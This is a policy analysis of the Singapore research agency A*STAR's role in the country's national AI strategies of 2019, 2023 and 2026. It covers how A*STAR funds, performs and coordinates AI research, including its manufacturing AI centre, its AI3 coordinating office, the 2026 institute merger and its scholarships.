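# A*STAR's role in Singapore's National AI Strategy and National AI Strategy 2.0

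## The two strategies and where they name A*STAR

The Agency for Science, Technology and Research, known as A*STAR, is the main public research agency in Singapore. It is a statutory board, a public body created by an Act of Parliament and overseen by a ministry, in this case the Ministry of Trade and Industry. It began in 1991 as the National Science and Technology Board. Its research institutes cover the biomedical sciences, the physical sciences and engineering, and some work on artificial intelligence. Public money for research in Singapore comes largely through the Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plans. Each plan is a five-year budget, fixed in advance and divided among broad fields. Singapore published its first National AI Strategy in November 2019, during RIE2020, the plan for 2016 to 2020. A second strategy, NAIS 2.0, followed in December 2023, and an Update to it was published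 in May 2026. All three documents came from the parts of government that handle digital policy, not from A*STAR or its ministry.

Several other bodies come up throughout. The National Research Foundation (NRF), in the Prime Minister's Office, funds national research programmes. In 2017 it set up AI Singapore (AISG), the national AI programme for research, training and projects with companies. CNA reported in *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026) that AISG's new head comes from Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops and regulates the digital and media sectors. The Smart Nation offices, which steer the government's digital plans, have changed name and home. They were the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office in 2019 and the Smart Nation Group, administered by the communications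 ministry, in 2023. That ministry is now the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI).

A public body can do four different jobs in a national AI effort, and they are easily confused. It can fund research by deciding which groups get public money, including groups outside its own organisation, and paying them. It can perform research by employing scientists and running laboratories. It can coordinate by getting organisations that do not answer to one another to work on a common agenda, which it can do with little money and no legal powers. It can also set rules by issuing laws or official guidance on how others may build and use AI, as the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, does for banks.

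One body may hold several of these roles, even within a single programme. For example, a research institute that persuades a dozen companies to build a model with it is both performing research and coordinating it. But holding one role is not evidence of holding another. An institute that wins a large grant performs research but does not fund it, because the money comes from someone else.

### The 2019 Strategy

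Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, unveiled the first strategy on 13 November 2019, according to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019). The document, Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, is mostly about getting AI into use. Its premise is that the technology is often ready before anyone has redesigned the processes, systems and regulation around it. It aimed for Singapore to lead by 2030 in developing and deploying AI in nine sectors: transport and logistics, manufacturing, finance, safety and security, cybersecurity, smart cities and estates, healthcare, education, and government.

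From those sectors the government picked five National AI Projects to start with, and gave each a fairly modest first step:

- Intelligent freight planning would begin with truck trips to and from the seaport.
- Municipal services would get a chatbot to steer residents' complaints to the right agency.
- Chronic disease prediction would start from SELENA+, a system that reads photographs of the retina for three eye conditions, and extend it to cardiovascular risk.
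- Personalised education would pilot automated marking of English in selected schools in 2020.
- Border clearance would use AI to assess travellers' risk before they arrived, on the way to fully automated immigration.

Each project was meant to follow what the government called the AI deployment loop: define a problem, develop and test a solution, scale it up, and use the lessons to speed up the next round. The projects were also meant to guide investment in research, so the choice of projects mattered to research agencies. Manufacturing was one of the nine sectors but had no project of its own in this first set.

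Besides the projects, there were five "enablers", the strategies' term for conditions that AI development needs: partnership between researchers, industry and government (the "triple helix"), talent and education, data architecture, a trusted environment, and international collaboration. Research spending came under the triple helix. Smart Nation Singapore reported that more than S$500 million had already been committed to AI under RIE2020, with a further S$200 million over five years for supercomputing and faster networks.

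The government gave the job of coordinating this work to a new National AI Office, not to its main research agency. It had set up the office on 1 October 2019, six weeks before the launch, inside the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, close to the prime minister. MDDI described the office's task as setting the national agenda for AI and catalysing efforts across research, industry and government, which is coordination in the sense defined above.

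A*STAR's name appears in four places in the text of the 2019 Strategy. The most substantial is a box on the Human-Centric AI Programme, an A*STAR-led effort that brought together research groups from across Singapore to work on AI that people can teach and understand. There is also an interview with Ong Yew Soon, A*STAR's chief AI scientist, but it focuses on what he built at NTU, where he was also a professor. A short item on AI adoption in companies points small and medium-sized firms to "Ready-to-Go" AI tools that A*STAR had developed, and to T-UP, a scheme that gives firms access to A*STAR's experts. In a closing chapter of endorsements, Alibaba's chief technology officer lists A*STAR and two universities as partners.

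None of the five project descriptions names A*STAR, but this may not mean much, because those pages hardly name any agency as the builder of anything. The comparison with AISG is more telling. Smart Nation Singapore gave AISG its own box under the triple helix, credited it with more than 38 projects with companies, and set it a target of training up to 500 AI engineers over five years. AISG's executive chairman, Ho Teck Hua, called it "a key implementer" of the strategy. Nobody in the document makes a comparable statement about A*STAR. The document presents it as a research performer with useful work already available and, in the Human-Centric AI box, as the coordinator of one programme.

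### NAIS 2.0

Lawrence Wong, then a deputy prime minister and finance minister and now prime minister, launched the second strategy on 4 December 2023 at the opening dinner of the first Singapore Conference on AI. MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023) described a three-to-five-year strategy with two goals. "Excellence" meant building a few areas of strength in AI, and "empowerment" meant equipping people and businesses to use AI with confidence.

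The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) is organised around three "Systems" instead of flagship projects. The Systems contain 10 enablers, which are divided into 15 numbered Actions. The first System, Activity Drivers, covers industry, government and research. People and Communities covers talent, capabilities and "placemaking", which meant finding the AI community a physical home. Infrastructure and Environment covers computing power, data, a trusted environment and Singapore's standing abroad. A few Actions set numerical targets, such as raising the pool of AI practitioners to 15,000, but most give a direction without specifying quantities.

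Actions 1 and 4 bear most on A*STAR. Action 1 covers two kinds of AI centre of excellence. A company centre is a team inside a firm that develops AI for the firm's own business. A sectoral centre is meant to serve a whole industry by finding uses for AI that many firms share and bringing in researchers and smaller companies to work on them. In 2023 the government promised to anchor more company centres but only to "explore" sectoral ones. A public research agency is an obvious candidate to host a sectoral centre, because the host should not compete with the centre's members, but this is an inference from the design, as Action 1 does not specify a host.

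Action 4 commits the government to updating its national plans for AI research and development, covering research priorities, ties between universities and industry, talent, computing power and international collaboration. The government reasoned that a small country has to be selective, and chose three themes in foundational AI to begin with: reasoning, resource efficiency and responsible AI. For a research agency, this is the most consequential of the 15 Actions because the revised plans would shape what AI work public money could fund. Action 4 does not specify a budget or assign any of the work to a particular institution.

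None of the 15 Actions names A*STAR. They do not name the NRF either, the country's main funder of national research programmes, so an agency can be involved in the work without being named. The agencies that are named appear because they already ran a particular scheme. Action 7, on getting more companies to adopt AI, mentions an AISG self-assessment tool and a programme that IMDA ran with Enterprise Singapore, the business development agency. Elsewhere, the subject is usually "Singapore", "the Government" or "we".

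### The National AI Council and the 2026 Update

In his Budget speech on 12 February 2026, Wong announced a National AI Council, which he chairs, to provide strategic direction. Its members include Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong and the health minister, Ong Ye Kung (Mothership, 2026). The Council leads national AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare, sectors that made up around 40% of Singapore's GDP in 2025. The missions differ from the 2019 projects mainly in scale. Each aims to change a whole sector, using problems defined precisely enough to attract leading AI companies to work on them in Singapore. Singapore announced the finance missions in November. They cover financial crime, access to financing and safe transactions by AI agents (Low, 2026, *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions*).

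Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the Update on 20 May 2026. It keeps the 10 enablers of NAIS 2.0 and sets one refreshed priority for each. One enabler has a new name, since placemaking has become "ecosystem integration". MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), a factsheet that summarises all 10 priorities, does not mention A*STAR. The full document from the Government of Singapore does, in these places:

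- In the industry chapter, a photograph shows the launch of the AI Centre of Excellence for Manufacturing in September 2024. The caption gives its host as A*STAR's Advanced Remanufacturing and Technology Centre, and A*STAR also has the photo credit.
- In the government chapter, A*STAR appears with the Home Team Science and Technology Agency and the Government Technology Agency as a body whose specialist AI teams develop and deploy tools for public agencies.
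- The research chapter opens by crediting Singapore's standing to its universities and public research institutes, "including A*STAR and AI Singapore".
- A feature in the same chapter describes how A*STAR assembled a consortium of 17 companies, end users and government agencies to develop MERaLiON, a language model for the speech of Southeast Asia.
- Another feature, on visiting professors, lists A*STAR among five partners of Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich in a project to predict hip fractures.

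Nearly all of these passages describe A*STAR performing research or engineering. In the MERaLiON consortium it also coordinates, but only a single project. None of the passages describes A*STAR distributing research money. The chapter on a trusted environment, where the government reviews its AI guidelines, attributes the sector guidance to the Monetary Authority, the Ministry of Health and the Health Sciences Authority. Only the passage on specialist teams covers A*STAR's future work, and its sole commitment is that those teams "will continue to push boundaries".

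| | 2019 Strategy | NAIS 2.0 | 2026 Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 November 2019 | 4 December 2023 | 20 May 2026 |
| Structure | 5 National AI Projects, 5 enablers | 3 Systems, 10 enablers, 15 Actions | 10 refreshed priorities, one per enabler |
| New steering body | National AI Office (October 2019) | None in the 15 Actions | National AI Council (February 2026) |
| Where A*STAR is named | Programme box, interview, item on tools for companies, Alibaba's endorsement | In none of the 15 Actions | Industry, government and research chapters |
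| A*STAR's role there | Performer; coordinator of one programme | None assigned | Performer; coordinator of one consortium |

The entry for NAIS 2.0 covers only its Actions and leaves out the accompanying boxes and case studies, so the columns can't show whether mentions of A*STAR rose or fell. Counting mentions would be a poor measure anyway, because some passages describe relevant work without naming A*STAR. The main text on the manufacturing centre describes its work with close to 30 firms, but A*STAR's name appears only in the photo caption. MERaLiON also appears in the chapters on computing power, data and international standing, each time without naming its developer.

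### What a mention confers

Being named in one of these documents does not give an agency a budget or legal authority. The government had already committed the S$500 million in the 2019 Strategy through RIE2020. The Update similarly reports that the government, with the NRF's support, has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030, under a national research plan that Teo had launched in January. It breaks the commitment down by purpose (new research centres, applied research and engineering, and a pipeline of researchers), not by institution. The new centres will be in "our public research institutes", which could well include A*STAR's, but the Update does not name the hosts. How much of the money reaches A*STAR therefore depends on later funding decisions.

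A*STAR's legal powers come from the Act of Parliament that governs it, and a strategy cannot add to them. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, classes both NAIS 2.0 and the Update as measures of the executive branch. The government legislates when it wants binding rules. The Update mentions a Digital Infrastructure Act, which had yet to go before Parliament, to raise sustainability standards for data centres, and amendments to the Public Sector (Governance) Act to clarify when agencies may share data with outside bodies.

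An agency can also gain a role without being named in the strategy. Action 1 of NAIS 2.0 did not name A*STAR or firmly commit to a sectoral centre, but A*STAR was hosting one nine months later.

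## A*STAR as funder and performer of AI research

The government has announced funding for public AI research in two large tranches. The 2019 Strategy listed the first, of more than S$500 million, under RIE2020 alone. Lee (2026), in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, reports that what appears to be the same money came from both RIE2020 and RIE2025 and covered 2019 to 2023. Over those five years, it averages about S$100 million a year.

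The second tranche, which MDDI announced in *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), is at least S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030. It roughly doubles the annual rate, to about S$200 million, but is still a small part of public research spending. The current plan, RIE2030, has a budget of S$37 billion, according to A*STAR's chairman, Tan Chorh Chuan (2025), in *Strengthening Singapore's Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade*. The whole S$1 billion would be less than 3% of that budget, and part of it comes from the previous plan.

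Both sums are national totals. Neither the 2026 Update nor Teo's *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (2026), the speech in which she launched the plan, gives A*STAR's share. That share would also be hard to define because A*STAR hosts shared facilities such as the National Supercomputing Centre, so some of the money it receives pays for machines that other institutions use.

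The closest figure for A*STAR is the budget of MARVEL-AI, a platform for discovering new materials, which A*STAR leads with support from the NRF, the trade ministry and two economic agencies. The government put S$150 million into the programme in October 2026. *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI* (Subhani, 2026) describes the sum as initial funding from RIE2030. AI models predict which materials are promising, robots make and test them, and the models learn from each result. *Singapore invests S$150 million in AI-driven materials discovery* (Cher, 2026) reports that the platform can screen and test up to 470 metal alloys in a day, more than 400 times the usual number. This figure measures speed, not how many of the alloys will be useful.

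The S$150 million can't be treated as A*STAR's share either, because it is a programme budget and partners may receive some of it. It also shouldn't be added to the S$1 billion, because both draw on RIE2030 and may overlap.

### Receiving grants and awarding them

A*STAR competes for grants like a university does. The clearest recent case is AI for Science, a S$120 million NRF programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It offers Challenge grants for large projects and Catalytic grants for smaller, exploratory ones. NRF (2026) announced the first eight Challenge projects in June. A*STAR hosts two of them and co-leads a third at the National University of Singapore (NUS):

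- **mRNA vaccines.** A*STAR is building a set of AI models that design both the mRNA sequence and the tiny fat capsules that carry it into cells. The aim is to cut the design of a vaccine candidate from months to hours.
- **Catalysts.** With Imperial Global Singapore, A*STAR is training a model on an estimated two million or more data points about how atoms behave on surfaces. The researchers want to find promising catalysts at a fifth of the present time and cost, or less.
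- **Genomics.** With NUS, A*STAR is developing a model that reads DNA, RNA and gene activity together, since existing tools tend to examine them separately.

These are targets for projects that have only just started. Under the programme's awards, the NRF funds the research and A*STAR performs it.

The separation between funder and performer is weaker at the leadership level. Tan Chorh Chuan announced the awards as permanent secretary for national research and development, and he also chairs A*STAR (Lee, 2026, *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors*). The NRF's announcement does not explain how it chose the projects. But the results show no obvious sign of favouritism, as A*STAR and NUS each host two of the eight projects and four other institutions host one each.

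An agency can both receive and award research funding because the money is distributed in stages. The government sets the RIE budget and the NRF administers it. An agency that receives part of the budget may then award that part through a competition. If its own institutes can enter, it needs a way to judge them on the same terms as outside applicants.

A*STAR has a similar role in medical technology. A*STAR Research's *RIE2030* (2026), a feature in the agency's own magazine, describes the MedTech Innovation Development and Acceleration Scheme, which offers competitive grants. The grants let two initiatives that A*STAR seeded, the Diagnostics Development Hub and MedTech Catapult, steer early research towards products that hospitals and companies might want. The magazine does not give the size of the scheme or the amount that goes to teams outside A*STAR.

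There is less evidence that A*STAR gives out grants for AI. The leaders of its two research councils set out the agency's priorities for RIE2030 in the same feature. The science and engineering council covers most of the AI work, including manufacturing, computing and language models, while the biomedical research council covers health data, tools for predicting disease and new treatments. Nearly everything the leaders describe is work for A*STAR's own institutes or for joint laboratories with companies. Deciding what its own institutes will work on is an important power, but it is closer to management than to funding.

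A*STAR also earns money, or at least shares costs, through work with companies. TechNode Global reports a three-year, S$15 million partnership between Standard Chartered, a bank, and A*STAR's Institute of High Performance Computing, which includes a laboratory for AI in banking. It is unclear from the total how much the bank pays and how much A*STAR contributes in staff and equipment.

### The Human-Centric AI programme and ready-made tools

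The Human-Centric AI programme, which had its own box in the 2019 Strategy, included research groups from outside A*STAR. A*STAR was acting as a funder of AI research if it paid these groups, and as a coordinator if they used their own money.

Tan Sze Wee, then head of A*STAR's science and engineering council, set out aims for AI research in *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Economy*, a slide presentation from around 2017. Tan described the AI systems of the time as black boxes that lacked common sense and did not know what people needed or which social norms applied. Tan proposed systems that would learn from people's explicit instructions, their explanations, and the signals they give unintentionally. The systems would also have to explain themselves.

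A*STAR planned to apply this to advanced manufacturing and engineering. Tan listed uses including robots that work alongside people, decision-making aids, job-matching and personalised skills training. For other fields, A*STAR would work with the partners of AISG, which was concentrating on finance, healthcare and city management. This division was sensible because several A*STAR institutes already worked on manufacturing.

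Tan's involvement suggests that the council helped pay for the programme, but he gave no budget, funding source or list of partners, and his slides came too early to report results. The programme is therefore decent evidence that A*STAR could set a research agenda and gather other groups around it, but weak evidence that A*STAR funded those groups.

The same presentation gives the background to the "Ready-to-Go" AI tools that the 2019 Strategy recommended to small firms. A*STAR helped companies in three ways. Model factories let them see new manufacturing technology at work, Tech Access lent them public research equipment, and Tech Depot was to supply "plug and play" technologies for firms with different levels of skill. Tech Depot was based on the reasoning that small manufacturers can rarely afford their own research projects but may be able to use tools that others have already built and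 tested.

Enterprise Singapore now leads the largest new effort of this type, the Catalytic AI Solutions initiative, which will spend more than S$45 million over three years on ready-to-deploy AI for manufacturers. Fok (2026), in *EnterpriseSG to commit over S$45 million to help manufacturers adopt AI solutions*, lists uses such as product design, handling requests for quotations, production scheduling and predictive maintenance. The initiative is meant to address high development costs, a shortage of industry-specific tools and doubts about returns on investment. According to Xinhua's *Singapore sets aside 35 mln USD to help advanced manufacturers adopt AI* (2026), the participants will be solution providers, system integrators, trade associations and chambers. A*STAR may well supply some of the technology, but the budget belongs to Enterprise Singapore's initiative.

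### Three kinds of AI centre

Singapore uses the term "centre of excellence" for organisations that have little in common, which makes A*STAR's position look larger or smaller than it is.

| | Company AI centre | Sectoral AI centre | AI Research Centre of Excellence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop AI for a company's products, operations or customers | Solve problems that many firms in an industry share | Work on long-term questions in AI itself |
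| Number | Over 70 by May 2026 | Two: manufacturing (2024) and the built environment (2026) | Three planned |
| Host | The company | A*STAR hosts the manufacturing centre | Public research institutions, not yet named in the 2026 Update |

The Government of Singapore's examples of company centres range from Grab, whose AI adviser helps merchants on its platform, to a centre where Singtel and NVIDIA let other organisations test their ideas. These centres are part of the national strategy, but A*STAR does not run them, so their number does not measure A*STAR's work.

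The research centres matter more for an agency like A*STAR, because they will be fewer and better funded. Teo said that each would bring together established and younger researchers to work on "long-term, difficult questions", and that she wanted them to share their discoveries openly. The January plan gave four priority areas:

- resource-efficient AI, which needs less computing power and data;
- responsible AI, including protection against misuse;
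- emerging methods, such as models that combine several types of data or act autonomously;
- general-purpose AI, which can handle many tasks across different fields.

Tan Chorh Chuan said in December 2025 that there would be three centres for basic research. If the number stays at three, the centres can't match the priority areas one to one.

A*STAR is a plausible host because it is a public research institution with long experience in AI. But Tan did not say it would host a centre, although he announced in the same speech that two A*STAR institutes working on AI and computing would merge. Teo named no hosts in January either. Until the government names them, the research centres can't count as part of A*STAR's work.

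### The manufacturing centre

A*STAR's most distinctive role under NAIS 2.0 is in the Sectoral AI Centre of Excellence for Manufacturing (AIMfg). The trade ministry and A*STAR developed the centre and launched it in September 2024 as the first sectoral centre under the strategy. A*STAR's Advanced Remanufacturing and Technology Centre hosts it, and three other A*STAR institutes contribute expertise in manufacturing, AI and computing.

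A*STAR's *New AI Centre Of Excellence To Drive Innovation In Manufacturing* (2024) explains how the centre was meant to work. A company that is unsure about AI can start in a demonstration space. It can then try out tools in a "sandbox", a secure software environment, to learn, for example, what input data a model would need. If the idea looks promising, A*STAR's researchers develop a system with the company, help to install it, and train the company's staff to manage and update the model. Universities and technology companies can join a project where they have something to add.

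Alongside these custom projects, the centre develops standard models for problems common to many factories, which is the main reason to have a sectoral centre. If A*STAR built a new system for each firm, it would be a publicly supported consultancy, and the number of firms it could help would depend on how many engineers it could hire. A standard model is expensive to develop but much cheaper to reuse, provided that the second factory's machines and data are similar enough to the first's.

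The government's example is a predictive maintenance model for machines with rotating parts. It uses data from a machine to estimate when it will need repair, so that the owner can fix it before it breaks down but not much earlier than necessary. A*STAR had been working on the problem for years, and Tan Sze Wee's slides already included fault diagnosis, estimates of a machine's remaining useful life and better maintenance schedules. Manufacturers can deploy the AIMfg model without building one from scratch. The government does not report how many have done so, and that figure is needed to judge whether the sectoral approach is working.

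Participation has grown since A*STAR's *Launch of Sectoral AI Centre of Excellence for Manufacturing (AIMfg)* counted 13 companies at the start, and the 2026 Update reports support for close to 30 firms about 20 months later. But "support" could mean anything from advice or a trial to a system in daily use on a production line. The figure also does not show how many firms tried AI and gave up, or how many would have adopted it without the centre.

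The best documented project is with Sunningdale Tech, a manufacturer. It worked with AIMfg on a system that inspects products and detects defects. Early trials pointed to savings of over S$150,000 a year for each product. This is an encouraging result, and an unusually specific one for a government strategy, but several things are missing:

- The savings are expected, so they depend on the system performing as well in full production as it did in the trials.
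- The government does not give the number of products, which means that nobody can work out a total for the company.
- It does not give the cost of developing and running the system, or who paid. A saving of S$150,000 could repay the cost in months or take many years.
- There is no figure for accuracy. An inspection system can save labour and still be a bad investment if it misses more defects than people did.

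Even a full account of Sunningdale would cover only one case, which the government presumably chose because it went well. Judging the centre would require its annual budget, the number of systems still in use a year after installation, and the measured savings across all the firms it has worked with, including those with disappointing results.

In October 2026 Gan Siow Huang, the minister of state for energy, trade and industry, announced the centre's next phase. The centre will take on more complex manufacturing problems, support changes across a company's whole operation and try to spread AI more widely in the sector. Manufacturing makes up about a fifth of Singapore's GDP, so 30 firms is a modest base for that expansion. Better measurement will be more important in the new phase, because projects that change a whole operation are more expensive than an inspection system and their effects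 are harder to isolate.

A*STAR's main role at AIMfg is to perform research and engineering. It also coordinates work among manufacturers, technology companies and other researchers. The centre is not evidence that A*STAR funds AI research elsewhere, because its published description lists expertise, tools and training for companies, not research grants.

### From research to business

Singapore's research is often criticised for producing too few successful businesses. In CNA's *From lab breakthroughs to new businesses* (2026), industry leaders say that commercialising research successfully remains a challenge, even as AI speeds up discovery and product development. This is a weaker claim than that research seldom becomes a business. Testing the stronger claim would require data on how many projects had commercial aims and what fraction of those succeeded.

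A*STAR Research credits the agency with over 40 medical technology spin-offs since 2010, with a combined value of over S$1 billion. This substantial record suggests that some of the agency's research does reach the market. However, the valuation is an estimate of what the companies are worth, not what they earn, and a few large firms could account for most of it. A*STAR has also built dedicated support for new medical technology companies, so its results in that field may not carry over to AI.

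The evidence from AI is thinner. A*STAR's *AI for Education Programme* led to two spin-offs in 2022: nomopai, which helps students and workers with spoken communication, and KiteSense, which offers personalised learning alongside classroom teaching. Starting a company goes further than publishing a paper, but A*STAR's account gives no revenue or customer numbers for either firm. *How Singapore turns billion-dollar science research into real-world success* (Abdullah, 2026) presents success stories from the RIE plans in fields such as marine manufacturing and quantum computing. These successes show that public research can reach the market, but not how often it does.

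AIMfg doesn't settle the argument either, because it was designed to help existing manufacturers. If Sunningdale cuts its inspection costs, public research will have produced an economic benefit without creating a new company or a product to export, so counting only spin-offs would miss it. But that benefit wouldn't answer the critics' complaint, because a country could be good at helping existing manufacturers and still poor at founding AI businesses.

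The government seems to accept that there is a gap. CNA's *Singapore steps up efforts to turn research into real-world impact* (2026) reports a new Research Translation Grant, which will fund the development of early-stage technologies from public research until private investors can take them further. A*STAR plans to pair its inventions with experienced entrepreneurs, because its researchers may understand a technology well without knowing how to find customers or raise money. Under RIE2030, the NRF supports the early stages of this work and the trade ministry runs the schemes that help companies innovate and grow. This leaves A*STAR mainly as a source of technology and new ventures.

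## The AI3 office and A*STAR's part in building AI talent

A*STAR organises its research institutes mostly by discipline. For example, the Genome Institute of Singapore studies genes and the Institute of Microelectronics works on chips. This suits research within one field, but AI is useful in nearly every field, so several institutes can end up building similar tools without knowing about one another's work. A "horizontal" office works across the institutes on a technology or problem they share.

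By March 2021 A*STAR had 35 research entities and seven horizontal offices, including ones for AI, robotics, and health and medical technology. In A*STAR Research's *Building strong systems on deep pillars* (2021), Andy Hor, the deputy chief executive for research, said the offices would assemble teams from different institutes, reduce duplication and direct research towards national needs. He said they should "never replace the research institutes", which would still do the research. A*STAR later listed six offices, leaving out the one for social science.

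Hor wanted to judge the offices partly by the number of new proposals, completed projects, patents and licences. These are easy to count, but they mostly reward starting things and wouldn't measure other useful work, such as stopping two institutes from building the same model.

### What the AI3 office does

AI3, short for Artificial Intelligence, Analytics and Informatics, is A*STAR's office for coordinating the agency's AI capabilities, strategy and talent. It is also a "one-stop shop" for outsiders, so a company with a problem that AI might solve doesn't need to know which institute has the right expertise.

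The most detailed account of the AI3 office's work is an A*STAR job advertisement, *Manager / Senior Manager, Artificial Intelligence, Analytics & Informatics (AI3)*. The office belongs to the science and engineering council but also covers the biomedical institutes. Its staff review what the institutes can do in AI, develop the agency's AI strategy, and design large research programmes with leading scientists. They assess proposals for outside grants and for A*STAR's own seed grants, which are small sums for testing an idea. They also help manage the funded projects and plan how to commercialise the results.

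AI3's remit covers only A*STAR. The advertisement lists the NRF, IMDA, AISG and the universities as bodies to work with, but AI3 has no authority over them. The National AI Council sets national direction.

It is less clear how much authority the office had within A*STAR. At one point its head, Lim Keng Hui, was also executive director of the Institute of High Performance Computing, according to A*STAR's *Management*. This meant he knew the research well and had staff of his own, but he also ran one of the institutes he was coordinating, which could be awkward when two institutes wanted the same project.

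A hypothetical example shows how the office's duties might fit together. The project is invented, and the order of the steps is a guess:

1. A team at a computing institute wants to predict which patients will respond to a cancer drug. It knows how to build the model but has no biological data.
2. AI3 checks whether another institute is already working on the problem, and introduces the team to a biomedical institute with suitable data.
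3. The two institutes apply for an A*STAR seed grant to try the idea on a small dataset. AI3 helps to assess the application.
4. The trial goes well, and the NRF invites proposals for larger projects. AI3 reviews the draft, helps to find computing time and suggests adding a hospital.
5. The NRF compares the proposal with others, including some from universities, and makes the decision. AI3 has no vote.
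6. If the proposal wins, the NRF pays for the research, the institutes do it, and AI3 follows their progress.

In this example, AI3 could improve the proposal, and perhaps hold back a weak one, but it couldn't pay for the full project. Some real projects have a similar division between host and outside programme. For example, A*STAR advertised for a scientist to work with its researcher Joey Zhou on an AISG project called "Sequential Deepfake Attribution". The advertisement does not mention AI3, so the office may not have been involved.

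### The Centre for Frontier AI Research

A*STAR divides its AI work into basic research, which develops new methods, and applied research, which uses AI in fields such as manufacturing, transport, healthcare and education. Much of the basic work takes place in the Centre for Frontier AI Research (CFAR), which A*STAR officially opened on 7 December 2022. It began with three areas:

- **Artificial general intelligence**, meaning AI that reasons in a more human way and can deal with unexpected situations.
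- **Resilient and safe AI**, meaning models that recover when the data they meet in use differ from the data they learned from.
- **Sustainable AI**, meaning models that need less data, computing power and energy, as well as AI for environmental problems.

A*STAR now lists four research pillars for CFAR: AI agents that learn and collaborate (which it calls "Agentic Super Intelligence"), AI for science, ethical and trustworthy AI, and optimisation. AI for science is new to the list, and sustainability no longer has its own pillar. The change brings CFAR closer to the NRF's AI for Science programme, in which A*STAR already hosts projects.

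Basic and applied research overlap at CFAR. A*STAR describes CFAR's work as "use-inspired basic research", meaning research on fundamental questions that scientists choose partly because the answers would be useful. In research on resilience, for example, better methods for handling unfamiliar data would help the manufacturing centre reuse its standard models in new factories. A*STAR's *Fundamental AI* describes CFAR's methods as the building blocks of the agency's applied work, but gives no example of a CFAR method that a company has adopted.

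CFAR's work resembles what the government wants from its three planned AI research centres. But CFAR opened a year before NAIS 2.0, and the 2026 Update does not identify it as one of the three.

### The merger of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 A*STAR merged its Institute for Infocomm Research and its Institute of High Performance Computing into the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC). Both had worked on AI. The high-performance computing institute is best known for simulation, but one of its departments worked on deep learning, reinforcement learning and models that combine physics with data. Before the merger, it made sense for AI3 to keep the two institutes' work from overlapping.

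Tan Chorh Chuan argued in December 2025 that the merger would bring data, AI and computing "under one roof" and let A*STAR take on larger problems. He described the new institute as a "horizontal platform" for national work on AI, supercomputing, quantum computing and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of physical systems. Hor used almost the same phrase for the coordinating offices in 2021. The merger therefore gives a research institute some of the work A*STAR once gave to an office.

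According to A*STAR's *Research Capabilities*, IAIC is also organised horizontally within the institute, with specialist teams called "chapters" covering areas such as data, AI models, robotics, safety and computing. The chapters serve six fields: semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, sustainability, healthcare, digital services and "Hub of the Future", which includes transport and urban planning. A healthcare project, for example, can draw its team from several chapters. A*STAR also places CFAR and a centre for online safety within IAIC.

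This should make coordination easier, because one executive director, Su Yi, now leads staff who used to work under two. He also has relevant experience from helping to lead the horizontal office for medical technology. But the institute took over all existing projects when it opened, so most of its early results will come from work the old institutes began.

### Whether AI3 still exists

AI3 probably no longer operates as its website describes. The newest item on its news page, A*STAR's *The Latest*, dates from September 2024. In January 2026, A*STAR advertised for someone to shape its AI strategy and convene programmes that fulfil NAIS 2.0. This sounds like AI3's job, but the post was in the Digital Tech and Computing Cluster, another part of the science and engineering council. The cluster's July advertisement, A*STAR's *Assistant Director, Digital Tech & Computing* (2026), listed designing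 programmes and assessing proposals among the duties. Neither advertisement mentioned AI3.

However, the cluster and AI3 overlapped while both were active. A*STAR's 2024 advertisement, *Senior Assistant Director / Assistant Director, Digital Tech & Computing Cluster, SERC*, already lists very similar duties. The organisation charts don't settle whether the cluster replaced AI3, because A*STAR left AI3 off both the 2025 and 2026 charts. Most likely, the cluster absorbed AI3's work without A*STAR formally announcing it.

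The merger still leaves AI work to coordinate across A*STAR, whoever does it, because IAIC does not include the biomedical institutes, the manufacturing institutes or the institute for materials research, all of which have uses for AI. The biomedical council is building its own capacity. A*STAR's *Assistant Director/Senior Assistant Director (Data, AI & Compute Infrastructure)* (2026) advertises a job developing the council's computing and data systems and teaching biomedical researchers to use AI. A*STAR's *Senior Manager / Manager, Community, Scientific Data Strategy Office* (2026) describes another office that works across the institutes, on scientific data.

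Some of this separation makes sense because biomedical researchers handle patient data and laboratory equipment that a general AI institute may not understand well. But the council could also buy computing systems that IAIC already has, or train people in tools that don't work with the rest of A*STAR's data. The horizontal offices set out to solve this problem in 2021.

### How A*STAR develops researchers

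A*STAR contributes to AI talent mostly in research. It pays for students to become scientists, shares senior researchers with universities, and lends its staff's expertise to companies.

Scholarships are the largest of these efforts. In 2025 A*STAR reported that its scholarships had supported over 1,300 researchers since 2001, and that 79 new scholars would begin undergraduate or PhD studies that year. Tang (2026), who heads the academy that runs the scholarships, put the scholar community at almost 2,000. The larger figure may include students who are still in training. Both figures cover all sciences, and A*STAR does not give a separate one for AI.

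AI students can apply through more than one route. A*STAR's 2026 brochure lists computing and information sciences among the subjects for its overseas PhD scholarship, and a computing specialisation under its four-year scholarship for PhDs in Singapore. CFAR also takes on affiliated PhD students, who get access to its researchers and bring it new ideas, according to A*STAR's *Affiliated PhD Students*.

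Joint appointments let one person hold posts at A*STAR and a university, and Ong Yew Soon is the best-known case in AI. A*STAR's *Professor Ong Yew Soon* records that he became the agency's chief AI scientist on 1 May 2019 while remaining a professor at NTU. He held the post until 2026, when he became a Distinguished AI Fellow, a role NTU also describes as a joint appointment. A*STAR's *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025* credits him with an important part in establishing CFAR.

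An arrangement like Ong's can connect a university's students with A*STAR's laboratories and industrial partners. But it doesn't increase the number of researchers in Singapore, and adding NTU's AI staff to A*STAR's would count Ong twice.

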